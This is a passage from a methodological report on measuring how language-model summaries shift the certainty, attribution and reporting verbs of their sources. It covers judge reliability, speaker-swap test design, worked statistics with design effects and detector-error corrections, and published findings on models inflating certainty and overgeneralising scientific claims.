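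Asking the judge to reason first improved its detection of real changes, from 80 to 91 for raised certainty and from 88 to 99 for lowered certainty, but its recognition of ties fell from 73 to 62. In some explanations, the judge analysed a trivial difference, such as "may serve" against "could function as", until it produced a reason to choose one side.

The method has been properly tested only on single sentences. For whole documents, Belem and colleagues added an alignment step in which the judge first finds each claim's counterpart in the summary. They tried this on 160 rewrites of medical reports with known changes and got mostly sensible results, but they have not compared them with human judgements. Asking about confidence also misses some stance shifts. "The company said that the valve leaked" and "the company admitted that the valve leaked" may sound equally confident, although the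 second implies fault.

### What low human agreement means

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues showed 240 pairs of sentences to people in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person compared 20 pairs, and the researchers kept 129 of the 138 people after checks for inattention. Agreement among them was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). An unscreened group might have agreed even less, because the study admitted only people who gave the majority's answer on at least four of five practice pairs.

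The annotators disagreed too much for any one person's answers to serve as the correct ones, so Belem and colleagues compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. The mean correlation was 0.34 for the human annotators and 0.47 for the judge, which means the judge was closer to the general view than a typical person was. It also beat the best earlier classifier by 0.16.

About eleven people rated each pair, and their average is much more reliable than the individual ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of averaged ratings, suggests that the average of eleven has a reliability of nearly 0.8. This estimate uses alpha as a reliability score, which is only roughly right, but it shows why a study with one or two annotators per pair would be weak evidence about certainty.

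A correlation of 0.47 is still modest. It's enough for using the judge to compare two models over hundreds of summaries, since random errors partly cancel out, but not for relying on its verdict about a single summary. If most readers overlook a kind of stance shift, a judge that matches the average reader will miss it too.

People disagree most when a claim's certainty has changed little or not at all. Three members of Belem's team labelled 150 of the controlled pairs. Their kappa was about 0.74 for pairs in which the certainty had changed but only 0.22 for pairs in which it hadn't. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a tiny difference counts, which a stricter definition could partly settle. Training also helps. Pei and Jurgens gave their annotators an hour of instruction and several rounds of discussion, and the annotators reached an alpha of 0.67.

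Agreement is higher still when annotators mark words and don't have to judge impressions. For PolNeAR, alpha was 0.75 for deciding which words belonged to the source, the cue or the content. For the Santa Clara benchmark, it was above 0.88 on every element, though on only six articles and with a measure that accepted near matches. An evaluator can therefore have people mark the speaker, the verb and the hedge in both texts to get a fairly solid record of what changed. Judging whether the change makes the claim sound more certain requires several readers per pair.

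The choice of detector then depends on the job:

| Job | Suitable detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking hedges across thousands of texts | Fixed word list | Cannot show what happened to a particular claim |
| Finding a lost "not" | Word list, after alignment | Misses indirect negation, such as "lacks" |
| Finding a lost hedge or attribution | Model that labels one sentence at a time, with code to compare the results | Misses about one hedge in five and two attributions in five |
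| Finding a changed reporting verb | Model that extracts speaker and verb, followed by a table of verb classes | Overlooks rarer verbs and unnamed speakers |
| Measuring how often certainty rises or falls | Pairwise judge, with both orders and some unchanged pairs | Sees changes in some pairs that have none |
| Deciding whether one summary is seriously misleading | Several people who read both texts | Slow, and readers disagree about slight changes |

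## Designing a test and computing the measures

A detector can count the verbs in a thousand summaries, but the count doesn't explain a difference. If a model writes "claimed" more often for one party than for another, it may be treating the parties unequally, or the articles may have given that party's statements less support. Whether an evaluator can tell which explanation is right depends on how they choose and edit the texts.

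### Real articles and constructed pairs

Real articles are the obvious choice because people ask models to summarise them, but they differ in more than the speaker. Xia and colleagues tested AI browsers on 13,777 news articles and found that the summaries neutralised 33 per cent of articles critical of Democrats but only 23 per cent of those critical of Republicans. At least part of this gap comes from differences between the articles rather than political slant in the summaries. When the researchers read a sample of 20 partisan articles with their summaries, they noticed that articles against Republicans tended to consist entirely of criticism. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, so a summary could omit it simply because it was short. A sample of 20 articles is too small to show how much of the gap this explains.

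Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, showed that real articles can badly mislead an evaluator. They built simple summarisers whose bias they knew in advance. One picked three sentences at random, and another was deliberately sexist, picking sentences with male words from sports articles and female words from family articles. On a bias measure where zero means an equal split between men and women, the random summariser scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. The articles mentioned men more often than women, and the random summariser reproduced that imbalance, while the sexist one happened to offset it.

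Comparing each summary with the proportions in the articles lowered the random summariser's score to 0.02. But adjusting for one known imbalance doesn't remove the others. A third summariser, which ignored gender but took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, still scored worse than the sexist one (0.14 against 0.10).

The alternative is to write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, as Zahraei and colleagues did, so that any consistent difference between the summaries comes from that change. Invented texts are less realistic, however. They are usually short and tidy, and a model may treat them differently from a long article with several speakers and digressions. Editing real articles to create the pairs is a good compromise.

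### The speaker-swap test

In a speaker-swap test, the evaluator takes an article, makes a copy in which the two sides' names change places, and has the model summarise both versions. Here is an invented example:

> The Civic Party said that the new tax would raise rents. The Land Party said that it would not.

In the copy with the party names swapped, the Land Party predicts higher rents and the Civic Party denies it. If the model writes "the Land Party claimed" in both summaries, the doubt expressed by "claimed" depends on the party's name. If it uses "claimed" for the rent prediction both times, the doubt depends on the prediction or its place in the article, because the swap changes neither.

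Zhou and Tan (2023) ran a large test of this kind in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*. They took 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and replaced Trump's name with Biden's, Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's. They did the same in the other direction with 85,952 articles about Biden. They compared each original article's summary only with summaries of its edited versions, and divided their counts by summary length because swapping names changed the lengths slightly.

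Including presidents other than Biden helps with interpretation, because a difference between Trump and Biden alone could come from either name. All three summarisers that wrote their own sentences named the politician more often when any of the other presidents replaced Trump. Zhou and Tan counted names and titles, not reporting verbs, and their summarisers predate today's chatbots, so the study is more useful now for its design than for its results. With this many articles, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so an evaluator should always report the size of the difference as well as its significance.

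A drawback of swapping real people is that models' training data contains information about them. The summaries tended to call Biden "Vice President", even for articles from 2021, when he was president. Steen and Markert found that models sometimes put the original name back into the summary. A swapped article may also describe events that conflict with the training data, and any doubt in the summary could then be a reaction to the false history. The safest claims for a swap are ones that either side could have made, such as a cost estimate or a turnout figure.

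Steen and Markert also worked out how to check such a test. From 683 news documents they made 20 versions each, changing first names, pronouns and titles to vary who was male and who was female. They then ran three checks:

- They had GPT-3.5 rate summaries of the edited and original articles. The ratings were similar, so the edits had not made the articles noticeably harder to summarise.
- They had left words such as "chairman" alone, so they corrected these by hand in 100 articles and repeated the test. The results did not change significantly.
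- They asked one model to focus on the women in each article, to see whether the test would detect a bias they had planted. The model's score for favouring one gender rose from 0.04 to 0.71, meaning that the odds of a mention were 71 per cent higher for women.

Planting a bias is especially useful when a test has found no gap. For reporting verbs, an evaluator could instruct a model to be sceptical of the Land Party and check that the test then detects a gap.

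### Which texts to summarise

A summary can remove only the hedges in its source text, so a test on cautious texts will find more lost hedges than a test on blunt ones. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) compares eight journals from different fields. Thelwall used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to check whether full articles contained hedged results and to rate the strength of their claims from 1 to 10. In most of the journals, nearly all articles contained hedged results, but fewer did in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences.

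Thelwall also had the model rate the main claim separately in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals, but similar across the three sections in the humanities and social science journals. A one-sentence summary that sounds as firm as the abstract would therefore pass a test against the abstract but might count as inflated against the discussion. The evaluator has to choose one section as the source text and state which it is.

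A single model produced these ratings, and the articles all came from one publisher. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones because he was asking how a model would read the articles. He also points out that a model might rate certainty partly by topic, which could explain some of the difference between mathematics and sociology.

Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words in their radiology reports and 1.54 in their scientific findings. They chose half of their radiology sentences for sounding uncertain. That is sensible in a study of lost hedges, but the resulting rates don't apply to ordinary radiology reports. An evaluator who wants to study lost hedges and also get rates that apply to ordinary reports can sort the source texts by how certain they sound and report each group separately.

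### Lengths, repeated runs and comparisons

The shorter a summary has to be, the more words a model has to drop. In an early version of an experiment on stored notes, Kwon gave a model single notes averaging 60 characters and got back "compressed" versions averaging 90. The model didn't have to drop anything, so the test found no effect. Testing at, say, 200, 100 and 50 words shows whether attribution disappears gradually or only when space is very tight. A 50-word limit can explain why a summary leaves out "the ministry said", but not why it changes "said" to "claimed", which saves no space.

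Models usually produce a different summary each time, so one run per article mixes a model's tendencies with chance. Several runs give a better estimate for each article, but ten runs on 60 articles still show only how the model handles those 60, even though they give ten times as many verbs to count. The evaluator should therefore average the runs for each claim before analysing the results. Turning off the model's randomness is a poor substitute for repeated runs. When Belem and colleagues turned it off, the models changed the certainty of their sources more often, and most users would never see those outputs.

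Comparing the model's summaries with human-written ones shows whether the model does worse than the people it might replace. Belem and colleagues found that models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 44 to 75 per cent of their news versions, compared with 24 per cent for journalists. They treat this only as a rough check, because the journalists may have had other information and other aims. In a fair comparison, editors would work with the same articles, instructions and word limit as the model.

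Some texts go through a model more than once, as when an AI agent condenses its notes and later condenses them again. Belem and colleagues tested this by having models rewrite their own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original. Most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite for scientific findings, but certainty kept rising through the fifth for radiology reports. Comparing each version only with the one before would hide the total change, because each step from "could be" to "may be" to "are" can look small.

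### Four measures

Suppose the source text reports every claim with "said". For each claim that reaches the summary, a coder records whether it has a neutral verb, a distancing verb, an endorsing verb or no attribution. With N claims in total, of which D have distancing verbs, E have endorsing verbs and U are unattributed, the measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | What it tells the evaluator |
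|---|---|---|
| Change rate | (D + E + U) ÷ N | How often the standing of a claim changes |
| Attribution-loss rate | U ÷ N | How often the speaker disappears |
| Net shift | (E + U − D) ÷ N | Whether the changes favour belief or doubt, from −1 to +1 |
| Gap in net shift | Net shift for side A − net shift for side B | Whether the changes favour one side |

These four measures cover verbs and attribution. They don't change when a summary turns "said that the wall may have failed" into "said that the wall failed", so hedges need their own measure, such as the certainty-distortion score.

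If the source text uses other verbs, the coder can score both texts as −1 (distancing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (endorsing or unattributed), then subtract the source's score from the summary's. Changing "claimed" to "said" scores +1 because it removes doubt.

Net shift counts a missing attribution as an endorsement, on the grounds that a bare assertion makes the claim the summary's own. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, includes a similar error called "viewpoint distortion", in which the narrator presents what a speaker said as true. But a model may drop an attribution only to save space, and the loss may matter little if readers would have believed the claim after "said" anyway. It's best, then, to also calculate net shift with U left out of the numerator.

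All four measures also exclude claims that never reach the summary. If a model drops most of one side's claims and reports the rest neutrally, its net shift is zero. Cunningham and colleagues handled this by scoring how much of what the summary attributed to each speaker in a debate was in their speech, and how much of their speech reached the summary. An evaluator of reporting verbs should likewise publish the share of each side's claims that the summary omits.

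### A worked example with 300 claims

In this invented test, the articles report 300 claims with "said", 150 from each side, and all of them reach the summaries.

| Wording in the summary | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral verb | 105 | 105 |
| Distancing verb | 9 | 24 |
| Endorsing verb | 12 | 6 |
| No attribution | 24 | 15 |
| **Change rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **Attribution-loss rate** | 16% | 10% |
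| **Net shift** | +0.18 | −0.02 |

The model changes the standing of 45 claims on each side, so the change rates are equal, but the net shifts favor side A. Side A's net shift is (12 + 24 − 9) ÷ 150 = +0.18, and side B's is (6 + 15 − 24) ÷ 150 = −0.02. The gap is 0.20, an advantage for side A equivalent to moving one claim in every five from neutral to endorsing. Without the unattributed claims, the net shifts are +0.02 and −0.12 and the gap is 0.14, so most of the gap doesn't depend on the disputed assumption.

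The clearest difference is in distancing verbs, which the model uses for 6 per cent of side A's claims and 16 per cent of side B's. To see whether chance could explain this, the evaluator divides the difference by its standard error. Across both sides the rate is 33 ÷ 300 = 0.11, so:

standard error = √(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/150 + 1/150)) = 0.036

z = (0.16 − 0.06) ÷ 0.036 = 2.8

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 2.8 is comfortably above it. But this calculation assumes that the 300 claims are independent, and they aren't. Claims in the same article share a topic and a journalist, and one summary may use "claimed" throughout. The standard adjustment is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

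design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of claims per article and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same article. Suppose each article contains five claims, all from one side, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, so the 150 claims on each side carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. Dividing z by √1.8 reduces it to 2.1, which is only just significant. If claims in the same article always got the same treatment, the design effect would be 5 and z would be about 1.2.

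With the same adjustment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in net shift is about 0.04 to 0.36. The model seems to favour side A, but the advantage could be slight or very large.

The design effect is useful for planning. Once there are results, the evaluator can use the clustered standard error described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). This method estimates from the data how far claims from the same article deviate from the average together, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess their correlation. Xia and colleagues instead used a regression with separate terms for each article and each news outlet, because three browsers had summarised every article.

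Both methods need enough articles. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20, a test that should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time may do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. The example has 60 articles, 30 for each side. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

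For Steen and Markert's planted bias, the width of the interval around the score of 0.71 depended on which unit they resampled. They got an interval of 0.68 to 0.74 when they resampled the name assignments, and 0.63 to 0.80 when they resampled the articles. The wider interval is the right one for predicting results on new articles.

### Planning the size and fixing the test in advance

The example is too small to reliably detect a difference of the size it shows. If the claims were independent, an evaluator would need about 150 per side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 6 and 16 per cent. The design effect of 1.8 raises that to about 275 claims, or 55 articles, per side. At the example's size, the chance is only a little better than half. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation.

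Adding articles helps more than adding claims from the same articles. Articles that report both sides also help, because the evaluator can compare the sides within each article, and anything that affects both equally cancels out. A speaker swap has the same advantage, since it compares each article with its own swapped version.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which result counts. Distancing verbs showed the clearest difference in the example, but the clearest of three differences is more likely to be a fluke than one chosen beforehand. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, corrects for this. With three comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.017. After allowing for clustering, the p-value for distancing verbs is about 0.04, so that difference fails. The p-value for net shift is about 0.015, and it needs no correction if the evaluator named net shift beforehand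 as the main measure.

Evaluators also need to fix the verb classes early. If ten of side B's 24 distancing verbs are "insisted", and another evaluator considers that verb neutral in political news, side B's rate falls from 16 to 9 per cent and no longer differs significantly from side A's. Belem and colleagues had the same problem when measuring changes in certainty. When they counted only the changes that their judge called clear, and not the slight ones, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75 per cent to 4–16 per cent. Publishing the result under both a strict and a loose definition lets readers see how much it depends on the definition.

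### Correcting for detector errors

So far the example has assumed that the detector is always right. Suppose instead that it has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, meaning that it correctly leaves 97 per cent of other claims alone. The flags then include some false alarms and miss some real cases:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

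Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

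For side A, that is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ 0.57, or about 5 per cent. For side B, it is (0.16 − 0.03) ÷ 0.57, or about 23 per cent. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out for side A, where about four of the nine flags are false and the detector misses about three real cases. For side B, the detector misses about 14 real cases and raises only three or four false flags.

The corrected difference is about 18 percentage points instead of 10, but the evidence for it is no stronger. Dividing by 0.57 enlarges the difference and its standard error by the same factor, so z stays at about 2.1.

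The sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a hand-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for it. If the evaluator had labelled 100 distancing claims and 100 others, and also allowed for clustering, the interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 34 points. When distancing is rare, labelling more of the other claims is useful because a small error in specificity then matters most.

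Repeated resampling is another way to get the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study where a model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew a new random sample of the 82 reviewed papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the formula. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. An evaluator of summaries could do the same by resampling articles.

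The formula can't correct for a very poor detector. If the detector flags almost nothing, the true rate could still be high, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) explains in a study of model judges that check automated customer conversations. The study also warns against mixing units. A sensitivity measured per summary (whether the detector flags a summary that contains a distancing verb) can't correct a rate measured per claim.

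The formula as given handles one yes-or-no question. Correcting the whole net shift requires a table of how often the detector mistakes each of the four kinds of wording for each of the others.

### How a detector can create a false gap

The correction above used the same sensitivity and specificity for both sides. Suppose the model actually distances 5 per cent of claims on each side, so there is no difference at all. The detector's sensitivity is 0.60 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for side A and only 0.86 for side B. This could happen if side B consists of insurers, whose articles are full of people who "claimed" compensation in the ordinary legal sense. The detector would flag:

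side A: 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 6 per cent

side B: 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.95 = 16 per cent

These are the rates in the worked example, and here the difference comes entirely from the detector. Correcting both sides with a specificity of 0.97 would again give 5 and 23 per cent, widening the false gap. Side B's rate returns to 5 per cent only if it is corrected with a separate specificity.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data when comparing how accurately two models answered exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a judge that guesses at random scores zero. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Using a shared correction for both models, Fiedler got a confident result that the better model was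 worse.

An evaluator should therefore hand-label claims from each side separately and compare the two values of J. A shared correction isn't safe if the values clearly differ, and it may not be safe even if they don't, because a small sample can easily miss a difference. Labelling both sides takes more work, but a claim of political bias shouldn't rest on the assumption that the detector works equally well on both.

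A programming error can have the same effect. Kwon was comparing two formats for stored notes and asked a model judge to quote any words that showed doubt. When a note contained two such phrases, the judge's reply didn't have the expected structure, and the program recorded the doubt as lost. These notes had preserved doubt best, and one format produced more of them. Fixing the error reduced the other format's apparent advantage from 9.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

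### Other ways a test goes wrong

Misaligned claims are common because summaries merge speakers. Xia and colleagues had a person examine 163 sentences that the articles did not support, and 51 of them had attribution errors. A typical error turned "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". A detector might then compare A's original verb with a verb that the summary uses for B. Signs of misalignment include a large share of uncheckable claims, especially on one side, and flagged pairs that a reader finds are about different things.

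Length can look like bias if one side's claims come from longer articles or end up in shorter summaries. An evaluator can check for this by comparing only summaries of similar length and seeing whether the gap between the sides shrinks. Belem and colleagues found in a regression that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain, but that news rewriting still raised certainty after allowing for length. They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. For several models, about half of these still sounded more certain in the news task, so shortening was only part of the cause.

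A test with too few wordings can produce a result that holds only for those wordings. Kwon found no clear effect with ten claims but a clear one with sixty. The evaluator can leave out one claim at a time to see whether the result depends on two or three of them. It also helps to count how many claims show an effect in each direction, because one extreme claim can't dominate that count.

A judge from the same model family as the summariser may share its biases. If both treat "noted" as neutral, the judge will miss the endorsement each time the summariser adds it. The usual sign of a shared bias is that the models' ranking changes when a judge from another company scores the same summaries. Kwon rescored stored notes with one fixed judge and got 98 per cent agreement with the original scores, but both judges were Claude models, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Belem and colleagues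 ran a stronger check by repeating their analysis with an older classifier of a different kind, which found fewer changes overall but similar differences between tasks.

The hardest problem is that one side's claims may have better support. If the articles back side A's statements with police figures and leave side B's unsupported, a model that writes "showed" for A and "claimed" for B may be responding to the evidence. This is still a stance shift under the fidelity standard, because the source used "said" for both, but a shift made in response to the evidence isn't favouritism towards side A.

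Swapping the speakers' names can separate the effect of the names from the effect of the claims. Suppose the gap, always calculated as side A's net shift minus side B's, is +0.20 in the original articles and −0.08 after the swap. If the two effects add up, the original gap is their sum and the swapped gap is the name effect minus the claim effect. The name effect is then (0.20 − 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.06, and the claim effect is (0.20 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.14. In this case, 30% of the original gap would come from who was speaking, and the rest from what they said and where it appeared in the article.

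## Findings on certainty and lost attribution

The most detailed evidence on changed certainty comes from science and medicine. Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific findings for newspaper readers and the X-ray sentences for patients. A model judge compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of its source. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty rose or fell.

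| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model changed the certainty of more than a third of its scientific paraphrases, even though paraphrasing one sentence gives little reason to shorten it or make it more exciting. The problem was much worse in the news task for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini, but only slightly worse for gpt-5.4-nano and Llama.

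Most of the changes are slight. By the stricter count, only 4 to 16 per cent of the news versions changed. The judge also makes mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates on the controlled pairs, lowers the smallest paraphrase rate from 37.5 to about 30 per cent and leaves the largest news rate at about 76 per cent. These corrected rates are rough estimates, because changes that a model makes unprompted are probably harder to detect than planted ones.

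### More often up than down

In the science tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama, raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama was the only model that mostly lowered it. Inflated certainty is therefore common, but an evaluator can't assume it for an untested model or a new kind of text.

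There is little room to lower the certainty of a heavily hedged sentence or raise that of a blunt one. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain scientific findings. The models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. The two rates would be about the same if the models were simply moving every sentence towards a moderate level of certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini even raised the certainty of about a fifth of the most certain findings.

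### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with larger models from three of the families. They published the total rate and the rate of increases, and the rate of decreases is the difference between them.

| Model | Any change (%) | More certain (%) | Less certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
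| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The larger Claude models changed certainty less often than the smaller ones, almost entirely because they inflated it less. Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated certainty as often as its smaller relative and made fewer changes only because it deflated certainty less. The full gpt-5.4 changed the certainty of slightly more findings than gpt-5.4-nano, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. An evaluator who counted only inflation would conclude that gpt-5.4 was clearly the better of the two.

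The judge is itself a GPT model, but the GPT models ranked in the same order when Belem and colleagues rescored the rewrites with the older classifier.

Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty when they paraphrased radiology text. The largest in each family changed the certainty of 19 to 27 per cent of sentences. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

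### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

People rarely ask a model to rewrite a single sentence, so Belem and colleagues also gave the models 500 abstracts from 2020, before language models were in wide use, and the full findings sections of 800 radiology reports. One task was to summarise an abstract in one sentence for a literature review, which is close to how many researchers use these models.

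Certainty changed in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims from abstracts and 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences from radiology reports, much lower rates than for the single sentences Belem and colleagues tested. Part of the difference comes from the material. Belem and colleagues had picked half of their sentences for sounding uncertain, whereas most sentences in a radiology report are plain descriptions. The document-level judge has also not yet been checked against human judgements, and the published rates for abstracts don't separate summaries from paraphrases.

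A low rate of change per claim can still affect many documents. If a rewritten abstract contains five claims and each has a 20 per cent chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 67 per cent, assuming the changes are independent. The changes to abstracts also went mostly one way, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease.

Repeated paraphrasing greatly increased the share of radiology sentences that were inflated, meaning more certain than their source. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 20 per cent after one paraphrase to 40 per cent after five. The share that became less certain hardly rose for any model. Inflated sentences rarely returned to their source's level of certainty, while sentences that had become less certain were more likely to end up inflated. In one chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that were "suggested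 by" the image and then infiltration "evidenced by" it.

### From "provide evidence" to "discovered"

Some of this inflation happens in the reporting verbs. Belem and colleagues singled out Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini for verbs like "discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the verbs of the source text.

Belem and colleagues printed all five models' versions of three randomly chosen findings. One source text read "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Qwen wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, and Llama wrote that researchers "have found" it. Only gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence". The other four models produced 12 versions across the three findings, and ten of these contain an endorsing verb, such as "discovered", "found", "confirmed" or "demonstrated", that the source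 text did not use. Three findings are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can make this change routinely when writing in a news style.

Plain paraphrase can also strengthen a claim. Gemini changed "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact" to say that the analysis "proves" it. Both verbs endorse the claim, so a table with only neutral, distancing and endorsing verbs would not record the change, even though "proves" is stronger.

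Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change that is easier to miss when it rewrote a sentence from a study of alcohol advertising. In the original, three in four participants "perceived" the advertisements to break at least one rule of an advertising code. In the rewrite, they "identified" the advertisements as breaking it, which presents the participants' opinion as a correct observation and implies that the advertisers broke the code. A count of hedges would have missed this change because the sentence contained no conventional hedge.

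Verbs can also become weaker. One source text stated that higher crop yields were "shown to be more effective" in reducing land use when combined with other measures, but the rewrite began "The results suggest". Belem and colleagues did not count verbs, so their rates for either kind of distortion don't separate changed verbs from lost hedges or added words such as "significantly".

### Overgeneralised science summaries

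A summary can also overstate a finding by applying it to more people than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or limit on whom it covers
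- a result in the present tense, as when "was associated with" becomes "is associated with"
- a recommendation, as when a description of a diet's effects becomes advice to follow it

A summary can broaden a claim's scope while keeping every hedge. Many of the broadened claims contain "may" or "suggests" but still give readers more confidence than the study justifies. One trial concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, although the trial's conclusion mentioned neither safety nor use beyond 26 weeks.

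All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries in each set of 100 contained one. Some models also received a prompt not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
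| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

As with certainty, most errors went one way. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the conclusions and narrowed three.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation is too firm for the newest version they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its count was almost identical to ChatGPT-4.5's (40 and 41), but only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant (p = 0.064 and p = 0.047). Claude's count also rose with each version. They found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

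Overall, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.9, 95 per cent interval 1.1 to 3.3). DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

Later results make it doubtful that this is a general rule. When Belem and colleagues told newer models to preserve meaning and not to hallucinate, the models changed certainty less often. The two studies also found different effects from turning off randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, and they advise users to do it. Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. Both results can be right, since the studies measured different things on different models, but someone who follows the 2025 advice may get narrower conclusions that sound more certain.

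### How human writers compare

Human writers exaggerate too. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them. About 40 per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper, and 33 per cent made a stronger causal claim. Of the releases about animal research, 36 per cent applied the result to humans more firmly than the paper did. News stories mostly followed the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. A faithful AI summary of an exaggerated press release will repeat the exaggeration.

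The journalists in Belem's comparison changed the certainty of 23.9 per cent of findings, against 44 to 75 per cent for the models. Correcting for the judge's errors, as above, would lower the journalists' rate to about 13 per cent and widen the gap.

However, the comparison wasn't controlled, and the choice of findings may have made journalists look more careful than they are. Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match in content, which may have excluded the stories that distorted a finding most.

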